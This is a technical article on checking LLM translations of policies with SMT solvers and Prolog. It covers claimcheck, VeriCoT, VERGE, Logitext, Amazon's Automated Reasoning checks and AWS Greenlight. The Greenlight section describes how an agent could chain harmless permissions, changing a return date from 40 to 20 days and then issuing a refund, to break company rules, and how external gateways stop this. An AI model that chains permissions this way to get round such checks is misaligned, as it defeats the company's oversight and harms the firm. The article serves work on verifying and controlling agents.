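The three studies measure faithfulness differently. Raza and Milic-Frayling counted correct answers to puzzles, and Amrollahi and colleagues counted rules whose two formulas agreed. Amster and colleagues used 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications, each labeled as matching or mismatched. Their score averages the share of matching pairs that the tool accepts and the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, so a tool that accepted everything would score 50%. In about a third of the pairs, the researchers had reworded the specification without changing its meaning, so a tool cannot do well by treating every edit as an error.

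claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1% in the four formal languages tested. A single model that saw the requirement and the specification together, with the same hints about harmless rewordings, scored between 83.0% and 88.9%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. For Lean, claimcheck actually detected fewer of the faulty statements, 88.4% compared with 95.9%.

The advantage may also disappear with better models. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the specification scored within a point of the single model in every language. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements written by models, in which direct judging beat the round trip. Every specification in their benchmark is a single contract or theorem statement, so the results don't show how well claimcheck would find one invented line among dozens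 of facts and rules.

A description in English can also hide differences between formulas. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, check that every clause of the description has a counterpart in the original and vice versa. One faulty formula received a perfect score on this test. It was meant to check that a list contains a newly inserted element, but it failed when that element was `null`, a case the description did not mention. Their system then looks for a case on which two candidate formulas differ and asks the user which verdict is right. In the experiments, software with access to the correct formula answered in place of the user.

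### False statements and shared assumptions

All these tests check whether a translation is faithful to the text, so a faithful translation of a false statement should pass. If Ana misremembered the 40 days, a formula that uses 40 still agrees with every example drawn from the text and passes the round-trip test.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a false theorem in a set of graduate-level mathematics problems. The theorem implies that some constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for every complex number z of size at most 1. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no such C exists. The Lean translation was faithful, and it passed both back-translation and direct judging by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Software that evaluated the formula numerically found a counterexample. This numerical check flagged 41 statements in the set that were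 labelled as correct, and experts confirmed defects in all of them. Such a calculation can't check facts about receipts and kettles.

Another of their cases was a genuine mistranslation. The source orders a sequence of complex numbers by absolute value, while the Lean version orders it by real part, an ordering that contradicts its other assumptions. Back-translation missed this too. A review of the proof revealed the contradiction, which led the researchers to develop an automatic check that replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tests whether the proof still works. The consistency check from the kettle example serves the same purpose in an SMT program.

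The tests can also miss an assumption that the model makes every time. The refund policy doesn't specify whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery, and the program counts from purchase. If the model makes the same assumption when it writes examples, they will also count from purchase, and the round trip will preserve that choice. claimcheck would expose the assumption only if the description mentioned the purchase and the judge marked this as a real difference.

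### The invented loyalty rule

In the refund example, the translator added a rule that the shop refunds items bought by members, and a fact that a member bought the kettle. Both lines would pass the example test. The model would use the comment above the rule to write one situation that satisfies it, in which a member bought the kettle and got a refund, and one that violates it, in which the member got no refund. Z3 would return sat for the first and unsat for the second, as expected, because the formula matches its comment. The test doesn't check whether the comment matches the policy.

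Requiring a single answer could even favour the program with the invented loyalty rule. If the only permitted answers were "refund" and "no refund", that program would pass, while the faithful program would fail because it doesn't settle the question. Allowing "not determined" as an answer removes this problem.

The rule would probably pass the equivalence test as well. Its English version would be something like "if a member bought an item, the shop refunds it", which is easy to turn back into the same formula. The fixed vocabulary offers some protection, because the translator couldn't write the rule if the list had no predicate for membership. But the translator could still assert the refund itself as a fact, since any useful vocabulary for this policy includes `refunded`.

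claimcheck would have a good chance of flagging the rule if it compared the whole program with the whole policy. The description would mention members and the policy doesn't. It might not flag the added "only within 30 days", because the judge could easily read the policy that way too.

A modified example test could catch the loyalty rule as well. The model would write situations based on the policy, without seeing the program, and Z3 would test them against all the axioms together. In one such situation, the kettle is returned after 40 days and Ana gets no refund. The policy allows this, so the expected verdict is sat, but the loyalty rule and its matching fact make it unsat. The test would catch the rule only if the model generated this situation and correctly labelled it sat.

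## VeriCoT and VERGE: tracing each premise to a source

An invented rule can pass an example test or a round trip because these tests compare a formula with its own description. Other systems check where each premise comes from. VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) does this for chain-of-thought reasoning. It translates the reasoning into SMT-LIB one step at a time and uses Z3 to test whether each step follows from what it has already accepted. If a step doesn't follow, a language model has to supply the missing premise and label its source.

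### How VeriCoT checks a step

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it still can't after several attempts, VeriCoT reports the step as untranslatable.
2. Z3 compares the formula with the statements accepted so far. If they rule it out, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. If the accepted statements entail the formula, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. Z3 discards any that contradict the accepted statements and tests whether the rest are enough to entail the step.
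5. If they are, VeriCoT accepts the premises and the step. If not, it reports the step as ungrounded.

The whole chain passes only if every step does. In Feng and colleagues' main example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023:

| Step in the reasoning | Premise added | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
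| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None needed | |

According to the paper, VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 at most. But this premise doesn't contradict that step, because an age of 14 is both "at most 15" and "at most 18". The wrong step would only be unproved, so VeriCoT should label it ungrounded. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need a lower limit, such as a premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

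Z3 checks only whether statements contradict or entail one another. Language models do the translation, propose the premises and label their sources. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can then review the premises. If a premise comes from a document, the judge is given the document and checks whether it supports the premise. If a premise comes from common sense, the judge checks only whether the premise is acceptable in context.

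Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. In one puzzle about animals, the reasoning included the false claim that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. A rabbit also eats a dog in the text, and VeriCoT found no premise to support the claim. The answer was still correct because it didn't depend on that claim.

The same example shows how a step can pass too easily. The last three steps became formulas of the form "if A is true, and A implies B, then B is true", which hold whatever the facts are. None of them asserts the conclusion, though the revised version of the animal argument does. VeriCoT's algorithm doesn't test for such trivial formulas, whereas Ganguly and colleagues screen them out when they collect solver runs for training.

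### What a pass predicts

Feng and colleagues tested reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions. Besides ProofWriter, they used BioASQ, which supplies abstracts of biomedical research, and SARA, which contains cases in US tax law. The column for chains that failed follows from the paper's other figures:

| % | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed | Right answers overall |
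|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 60.8 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

The ProofWriter results clearly support the paper's claim that a pass strongly predicts a correct answer. On the other two sets, the differences are 4 and 8 points, and only about 86 and 56 chains passed, so chance could explain both differences. The reasoning in these two sets also most resembles the reasoning in ordinary documents.

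Without premise generation, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Nearly every pass therefore depends on premises that a language model wrote.

When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues also gave the model the error report and asked it to revise the chain. The pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but overall accuracy rose or fell by less than 2 points. A small model trained on verified chains reached 51.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains.

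One of the revised chains contains a fault that VeriCoT missed. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. According to the document, they let through molecules with a mass of up to 1,000 daltons. VeriCoT turned this into the premise that *only* such molecules can enter, and labelled the document as its source. This is the same addition as "only within 30 days" in the refund program, and just as natural.

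In the original reasoning, large drug molecules passed through the pores, so VeriCoT reported a contradiction. The revised reasoning relies on a type of pore called Cx43, which according to the document admits both small molecules and macromolecules. Every step now passes. But VeriCoT has also accepted that Cx43 pores are hemichannels and that every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons. Any macromolecule could enter a Cx43 pore and, because that pore is a hemichannel, would have to weigh at most 1,000 daltons, so the accepted formulas imply that there are no macromolecules.

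Z3 finds no contradiction because all the formulas can be true if there are no macromolecules. Asserting that at least one exists would have exposed the problem. A consistency check can catch more contradictions if the program also asserts that the things its rules describe exist.

### Unsat cores in the refund program

When a program is long, a reader also needs to know which premises the conclusion depends on. An unsat core is the list that `get-unsat-core` returns, a set of assertions that contradict each other on their own. This is the refund program with the invented loyalty scheme and a label on each assertion:

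```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)  ; before set-logic
; ... declarations as before ...
(assert (! (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (<= (days x) 30) (refunded x))) :named policy-30))
(assert (! (= (days kettle) 40) :named days-40))
(assert (! (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (bought-by-member x) (refunded x))) :named member-rule))
(assert (! (bought-by-member kettle) :named member-fact))
(assert (! (not (refunded kettle)) :named no-refund))
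(check-sat)       ; unsat
(get-unsat-core)  ; (member-rule member-fact no-refund)
```

Apart from the supposition `no-refund`, the reader has only two axioms to look up in the policy. The core lets them skip two lines in this small program, but it could let them skip dozens in a program with fifty axioms.

If `no-refund` were missing from the core, the axioms would contradict each other on their own, and the proof would be worthless. Alloy, a tool for modelling software designs, highlights the core in red in the user's specification and uses it to detect checks that pass only because the specification contradicts itself.

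There may be several cores, and the solver may not return the smallest. Z3 doesn't minimise cores by default because doing so takes longer, as *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs* explains. It could therefore have listed `policy-30` and `days-40` as well, although the proof works without them.

Now suppose that the translator invented the loyalty scheme and also mistyped 40 days as 20. There are then two independent proofs of the refund:

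| Proof | Unsat core |
|---|---|
| Through the loyalty scheme | `member-rule`, `member-fact`, `no-refund` |
| Through the 30-day rule | `policy-30`, `days-20`, `no-refund` |

Z3 may report either core. If it reports the first, deleting the loyalty rule and running the test again would reveal the second. The same step is useful when one of the proofs is legitimate, because a conclusion whose reported core contains an invented axiom may still have other support.

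A minimal correction subset answers a related question, namely which assertions to remove so that the rest are consistent. It is minimal if removing only some of its members would not be enough. In the program with two errors, `no-refund` alone is such a set because both cores contain it. But if we insist on keeping `no-refund`, one assertion has to go from each proof, for example `member-rule` and `days-20`. That is also a minimal correction subset, because removing just one of the two leaves a contradiction. So "minimal" doesn't necessarily mean "smallest", and logic alone can't determine which correction is right. (The proposal to show lawyers the decisive assumptions in a contract uses the same term for axioms to add.)

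### Correcting answers with VERGE

*VERUS-LM* (2025) used a minimal set of conflicting statements to help a model repair inconsistent rules. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses correction subsets to repair a model's answer. It translates the source text into axioms and splits the answer into separate claims. Unlike Proof of Thought, it tests both each claim and its negation.

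If the claims conflict, VERGE checks them in order from most to least confident. It keeps a claim if it is consistent with the source axioms and the claims already kept, and otherwise marks it for correction. This takes one solver call per claim, whereas checking every combination of 20 claims would take about a million calls. The result depends on the order, so VERGE may mark three claims when dropping two would resolve the conflict.

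In one example, every guest at a party drinks wine or beer. Guests who drink wine eat cheese, nobody who eats cheese likes fish, and Alan is a guest who likes fish. The model first answers that Alan drinks wine. VERGE detects the conflict and prompts the model to delete the claim, and the model correctly changes its answer to beer.

The core printed in the paper contains the claim about wine, the rules about cheese and fish, and the fact that Alan likes fish, but not the fact that Alan is a guest. As stated, the wine rule applies only to guests, so these four statements don't conflict without that fact. Either the program dropped the guest condition or the printed core is incomplete. A reader could notice the problem by comparing the core with the text.

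VERGE corrects the answer, and its revision prompt instructs the model not to weaken the premises. This makes sense if the source text was translated correctly. But if the translator had put the loyalty rule among the source axioms, an answer that Ana gets no refund would contradict them, and VERGE would prompt the model to change the answer. VERGE also has a language model add bridging axioms, such as a numerical limit for "small", and treats these as part of the source text.

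Claims about common sense, vague claims and claims about probability don't go to the solver. Five LLM judges vote on them instead. Each claim then gets a score: 1 if the axioms entail it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if the axioms merely allow it, and 0 if they contradict it. With m for the average and s for the standard deviation, the score of the whole answer is

m × max(0.5, 1 − s / (m + 0.01)).

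VERGE accepts an answer if it scores at least 0.75 and its claims are jointly consistent. An answer made up entirely of common-sense claims supported by the judges scores 0.9, so it can pass without the solver proving anything. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may trust such labels too much, and that a mistranslation can produce "verified hallucinations".

VERGE's worked LSAT example doesn't follow this formula. The question asks which schedule is possible, so a correct answer includes some claims that the rules allow but don't entail. In the example, three such claims get 0.95 each instead of the stated 0.7. With 0.7, the answer would score about 0.67, and VERGE would reject it.

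Singh and colleagues measured how much each kind of feedback helped GPT-OSS-120B. These are the averages over their six test sets:

| Version of VERGE | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system, with correction subsets | 74% |
| Unsat cores only | 67% |
| Sat or unsat only | 63% |
| LLM judges instead of the solver | 61% |

Accuracy was thus higher when feedback was more specific. These comparisons are more informative than those with ordinary prompting, because the same model's chain-of-thought score on FOLIO was 32%, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. Like VeriCoT's results, they measure whether answers are right, not whether the axioms match the text.

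### Conditions left in words

Some invented premises arise because a formula has to be more precise than the text, as when the shop's "reasonable time" for reporting faults became 14 days. Logitext, a system that Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, describe, keeps such conditions as text. With C for "the customer reports the fault within a reasonable time", the rule would be

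(faulty ∧ C) → refunded.

A language model decides whether C is true for a particular customer, and the solver applies the rule. The program contains no invented number, and a reader can see which verdict came from the model.

Logitext can also search for examples, such as a message that breaks a site's rules without mentioning violence. Z3 first chooses which conditions should be true and which false. A language model then writes a matching message and checks it against each condition. If repeated revisions fail, Z3 rules out that combination and tries another. Solvers are particularly useful for this search because, on some moderation policies, even GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the valid combinations that Z3 could list.

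Logitext's results for classifying given texts are mixed. Oh and colleagues compared it with ordinary prompting on five legal tasks, with 100 examples each, and five general language tasks, with 50 each. Logitext did better on seven of the ten tasks, by 1 to 12 percentage points. It did worse on the other three, by 12, 28 and 39 points, so its average was slightly lower, at 61.7% against 64.4%. A third method, in which the model wrote Z3 code for the task, averaged only 40.3%. On average, leaving conditions as text thus worked much better than formalizing them, but no better than ordinary prompting, which uses no solver.

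Many of Logitext's errors came from misjudged conditions. In some cases the model got a single condition wrong but answered correctly when it read the whole text. In a small test with 100 runs per message, the model usually judged a condition correctly in every run or incorrectly in every run, so comparing repeated runs would reveal few of these errors. A wrong verdict doesn't change the outcome if the rule requires only one of several conditions and another is met.

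### Common sense as a source

A stricter system could accept only premises with a written source. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a design called VFR-LLM, in which each constraint must be traceable to a passage of the problem and software removes certain unsupported rules. *VeriFin* (2026) checks numerical claims about companies against their official filings and gives no verdict if the filings don't provide the necessary support. Requiring a written source would exclude the loyalty rule and Ana's membership, but it would also exclude many harmless premises, including the one about Charlie's age.

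VeriCoT allows common-sense premises for this reason, and its judge approved 84% to 93% of them, depending on the set of questions. The judge is a language model checking premises that another language model wrote, and the paper reports no human check of its decisions. If a model justified the loyalty rule with the premise that shops usually give refunds to their members, the judge could approve that premise without finding it in the policy.

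In one of VeriCoT's tax cases, an overly broad rule passes the check. The text states that section 3306(c)(1) applies to agricultural labour, and the question is whether it applies to Bob, whom Alice paid $3,200 for farm work. One reasoning step is that the section covers *all* agricultural labour. VeriCoT supports this step by adding the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labour is covered, which it labels common sense. The premise and the step are identical as formulas, so the step passes. The actual section makes an exception for larger farm employers, so the rule would be wrong for them, although the answer about Bob is still right because Alice paid so little.

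The chain failed at first, but only because VeriCoT couldn't translate a remark that there might be jurisdictional implications. The model deleted the remark, and the revised chain passed with the overly broad rule still in it.

Veriframe, an agent tool described in *The Model Proposes, the Engines Dispose* (2026), does not count a claim as confirmed if the check succeeds only because of a rule the agent has just added without independent support. In the tax case, it would block the step until somebody found the rule in the statute. With VeriCoT's label, a reader can at least see which premise to look up, but has to know that a statement about tax law is not common sense.

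## Amazon's rule checkers: rules written once and reviewed by people

VeriCoT's premises change with every chain of reasoning, so someone would have to review a new set for each answer. Automated Reasoning checks, the Amazon service mentioned in the Hacker News discussion, instead test every answer against one fixed set of rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers the service to companies that want to check what their chatbots tell customers.

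*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported that Amazon's method "exceeds 99% soundness". A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, includes the counts behind this figure, which show more mixed results.

### From a policy document to a rulebook

The service works in two stages. The first three steps happen once for each policy, and the last two happen for every answer:

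1. Software splits the policy into passages. A language model translates each passage into SMT-LIB variables and rules, with an English description of every variable.
2. The software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning.
3. People review, test and correct the rules. This step is optional.
4. Three language models separately translate a question and the chatbot's answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. They may use only the rulebook's variables.
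5. An SMT solver compares the three translations and tests the conclusion against the rules.

Mistakes in the second step could be serious. If a policy counts one period from purchase and another from delivery, and the software merges them, both rules will use the same number of days.

Reviewers can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English that the software generates from templates. The testing tools may matter more, because people often approve faulty rules when they only read them. The solver can generate situations and the verdicts that follow from the rules, and a reviewer who disagrees with a verdict has found a mistake in the rulebook. Reviewers can have a lot to test, since the service produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables for one 274-page document.

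Unlike Proof of Thought, the service tests both the conclusion and its negation. With M for the rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, these are its main verdicts, with examples based on the 30-day refund policy:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | "You returned it after 20 days, so you get a refund" |
| Invalid | M and P entail ¬C | "You returned it after 20 days, so you get no refund" |
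| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither | "You returned it after 40 days, so you get no refund" |
| Impossible | M entails ¬P | "You returned it after −3 days", if a rule excludes negative numbers |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "Within a month" becomes 30 days in one translation and 31 in another |
| No translation | The rulebook lacks the vocabulary | "You earn loyalty points" |

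An example from An and colleagues shows what the solver contributes. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount, and a 10% tax is added at the end. Visitors can also buy credits in blocks of five, at 60 cents each, and use each credit as a dollar toward up to half the fee, but the discount then falls to 25%. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough.

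Without credits, the chatbot is right:

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75

With 15 credits, which cost $9, the fee before tax is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The visitor pays $23.125 of it in cash, so the total is

(23.125 + 9) × 1.10 = $35.34,

which is within the budget. The service therefore returns "satisfiable" and shows both scenarios. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer as valid.

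The chatbot can then revise its answer to say that $35.40 is not enough unless the visitor buys credits. But it could also write "since you aren't using credits, $35.40 is not enough", which would pass whether or not the visitor plans to buy any. The service tests premises only against the rules, not against the customer's records or intentions. If a chatbot wrongly tells Ana that she returned her kettle after 20 days and will get a refund, the service treats the 20 days as a premise, and the refund follows from it.

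### What the 99% counts

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about 59 documents from an existing dataset, ConditionalQA. They had 377 valid answers and 186 that the service should not approve. Fourteen of the 186 belonged to questions that the documents don't answer, and the researchers made the rest by altering valid answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or reversing a yes. They ran every example three times, which gives 1,689 decisions:

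| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A service that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, and one that approved everything would score 67%. The claim on Hacker News that the service is right more than 99% of the time when it calls an answer valid concerns a different measure. The service called 179 answers valid and was right about 169 of them, or 94.4%. It also failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, about 85%.

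Each answer was tested three times, so the ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four different answers, and the exact rate is uncertain. An and colleagues also acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

Requiring three translations to agree accounts for much of the caution, as the company's comparison with other methods shows:

| | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Right approvals (of 1,131) | Soundness | Approvals that were right |
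|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three matching translations | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three LLM judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Proof of Thought | 189 | 817 | 88.8% | 81.2% |

With a single translation, the solver did about as well as three language models that judged the answers directly. LINC made fewer wrong approvals than Amazon's service, but it produced no verdict in 696 cases. Proof of Thought approved a third of the answers it should have rejected, as expected of a system that treats sat as "yes".

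An and colleagues defend their measure by saying that their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. They add that a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to an employee. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself decided which answers to approve, so the increase doesn't show how many of the newly approved answers were right.

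The defence is reasonable where a wrong approval would have serious consequences, but it limits how many answers the service can approve. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are valid and the error rates stay the same. The service would approve about 134 valid answers and 2 faulty ones, and hold back the other 864. In the company blog post *Prove It, Part 2*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) promise "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA". The service can check every answer, but at these rates it would settle only about one in seven without revision or help from staff.

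### Reviewing an airline's refund rules

Nobody had reviewed the rulebooks in this test, so the 99.4% doesn't measure the effect of human review. An and colleagues studied that separately with the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They compared the model's first draft with a version that a person had corrected with the service's tools, using 62 test statements:

| | Valid answers approved (of 44) | Other answers approved (of 18) |
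|---|---|---|
| First draft | 11 | 2 |
| After review | 20 | 0 |

The review took several hours and clearly helped, although the checker still failed to confirm more than half of the valid answers. It made no wrong approvals, but it had only 18 chances to make one, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%. The result is also weaker evidence because the researchers held back only about a third of the tests, and some of the others had already guided the corrections.

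The first draft contained these two rules, here with shorter names:

flightOperated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund

deniedBoarding → refund

Ryanair's policy opens with the first rule and lists its exceptions further down, but the model translated the rule without them. A plain consistency check doesn't detect the conflict, because both rules can be true if nobody is ever denied boarding on a flight that operates. It appeared only when a test question described such a passenger. The service returned "impossible" and listed the two rules.

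The policy also contains an ambiguity that its text doesn't resolve. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. A language model drafting the rule has to choose one reading, but a reviewer can at least notice the choice and ask the airline.

### Tax rules written by people

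A study of tax law gives a better idea of how much correct rules help. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) used 100 cases from SARA that require calculating a person's tax, with Prolog as the solver instead of an SMT solver. In one condition, the language model wrote both the rules and the facts for each case. In another, it wrote only the facts and used rules that people had translated by hand when they built the dataset, and it also saw the five most similar cases with their hand-written translations.

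An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. The table gives right answers, wrong answers and cases without an answer:

| Right / wrong / none | Model answers directly | Model writes rules and facts | People wrote the rules, model writes the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
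| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

Hand-written rules brought large gains for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 and a small one for o3. DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing and made more errors. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning may distract models from the simpler job of copying facts into a given format. This is similar to how the puzzle-solving models worked on the answer instead of the translation.

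They caution that the last two columns are not directly comparable, because the hand-written rules took extra work. The worked examples must also account for part of the improvement. The statutes were easier to formalize than most company policies, since the dataset's creators had edited them to remove ambiguities.

The hand-written rules give the right tax whenever the facts are right, so GPT-5's nine remaining errors must come from the facts it wrote. If a model omits a dependent child, for example, Prolog may calculate the tax as if the child didn't exist. Using fixed rules prevents a model from inventing a deduction for one taxpayer, but it doesn't prevent the model from leaving out a fact.

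Requiring agreement reduced the errors here as well, but again left many cases unanswered. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted GPT-4.1's result only if it matched the model's direct answer, 47 answers were right, none were wrong and 53 cases went unanswered.

Whether that is worth it depends on the costs. They counted each unanswered case as a $270 cost, the average cost of filing a US tax return. Overpaid tax counted in full, and large underpayments carried a 20% penalty. On this basis, GPT-5 with hand-written rules cost $15.78 per case. Requiring two matching attempts reduced its errors from nine to six but raised the cost to $29.28, because it left five more cases unanswered. Amazon's preference for withholding approval would make sense only if a company's wrong approvals cost it much more than its referrals to staff.

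### Greenlight: rules for what an agent may do

AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released in preview on 1 December 2026, applies fixed rules to the actions of AI agents, such as issuing refunds or opening customer records, whereas Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's text. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts the rules from material the company selects, including written procedures and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to look for conflicts between rules and for ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before approving a rule change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

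The approved rules run in a gateway or sandbox outside the agent, so the agent can't edit them. Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination the company has not allowed. Amazon's AWS security blog describes an earlier product that checked each tool request in this way, using rules in a language called Cedar.

Greenlight goes further by examining sequences of calls. Suppose that the shop's agent may refund items returned within 30 days and may also correct return dates in the records. Each permission looks harmless. In SMT-LIB, a search for a way to misuse them could look like this:

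```
(declare-const days-before Int)   ; in the record at the start
(declare-const days-after Int)    ; after the agent's correction
(assert (= days-before 40))
(assert (<= days-after 30))       ; condition for a refund
(check-sat)                       ; sat: the agent can get there
```

Here `sat` is a bad result, because the agent can change 40 to 20 and then issue the refund. Forbidding corrections would mean adding the line `(assert (= days-after days-before))`, which would make the result `unsat`. The shop could also keep both permissions but block refunds on any record the agent has changed.

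Such a search can show that *no* sequence in the model breaks the rule, which testing a few sequences can't do. Amazon claims more than this. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". But a language model interprets the company's English before any proof begins. Garman also argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 35% of the time. Greenlight can block only errors that break a rule, so an agent could still refund the wrong customer while respecting every limit.

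### A consistent rulebook can be wrong

André Platzer, a computer scientist, objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that one can never be sure a translation from English is correct. Amazon's researchers largely accept this. An and colleagues write that the service's soundness depends heavily on the quality of the rulebook, and that tables, cross-references, ambiguous pronouns and unstated assumptions can cause trouble. They respond by letting people correct the rules and by measuring how often the whole process goes wrong. This is a good response for a company that can tolerate a known error rate, but it gives up the certainty that the word "proof" suggests.

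The analyst Frank Dickson similarly argues in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026, in Chinese) that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. Many companies' real policies are known only to a few experienced employees or consist of exceptions that nobody has written down. Greenlight's use of past tool calls might recover some of these policies, but it might also turn an agent's bad habits into rules.

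Once the shop has settled its rules, a model translating Ana's question can't add the invented loyalty scheme to get her a refund. But if the model invented the scheme while drafting the rulebook and the reviewers missed it, every member who asks will get a verified refund. The shop only has to find and delete the rule once, though.

Dickson credits Amazon with documenting Greenlight's limits in detail. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof doesn't catch an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. The permission check covers only the gateway that the company names and doesn't show that the agent can't reach another one. Some checks end without a conclusion.

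Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst whom CBINEWS also quotes, doubts that every policy can become a rule. A finance department can set a maximum refund, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers still needs a person to interpret it. Companies will also need help with the rules they can write. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told Amazon's consulting partners that customers "need your help" to put such tools into practice.

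Dickson recommends first running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would block, and naming an employee responsible for each rule. He would treat every result of the form "verified, provided that..." as a list of conditions the company still has to check. He would also keep a person involved in any action that can't be undone until the company has good reason to trust the rules.
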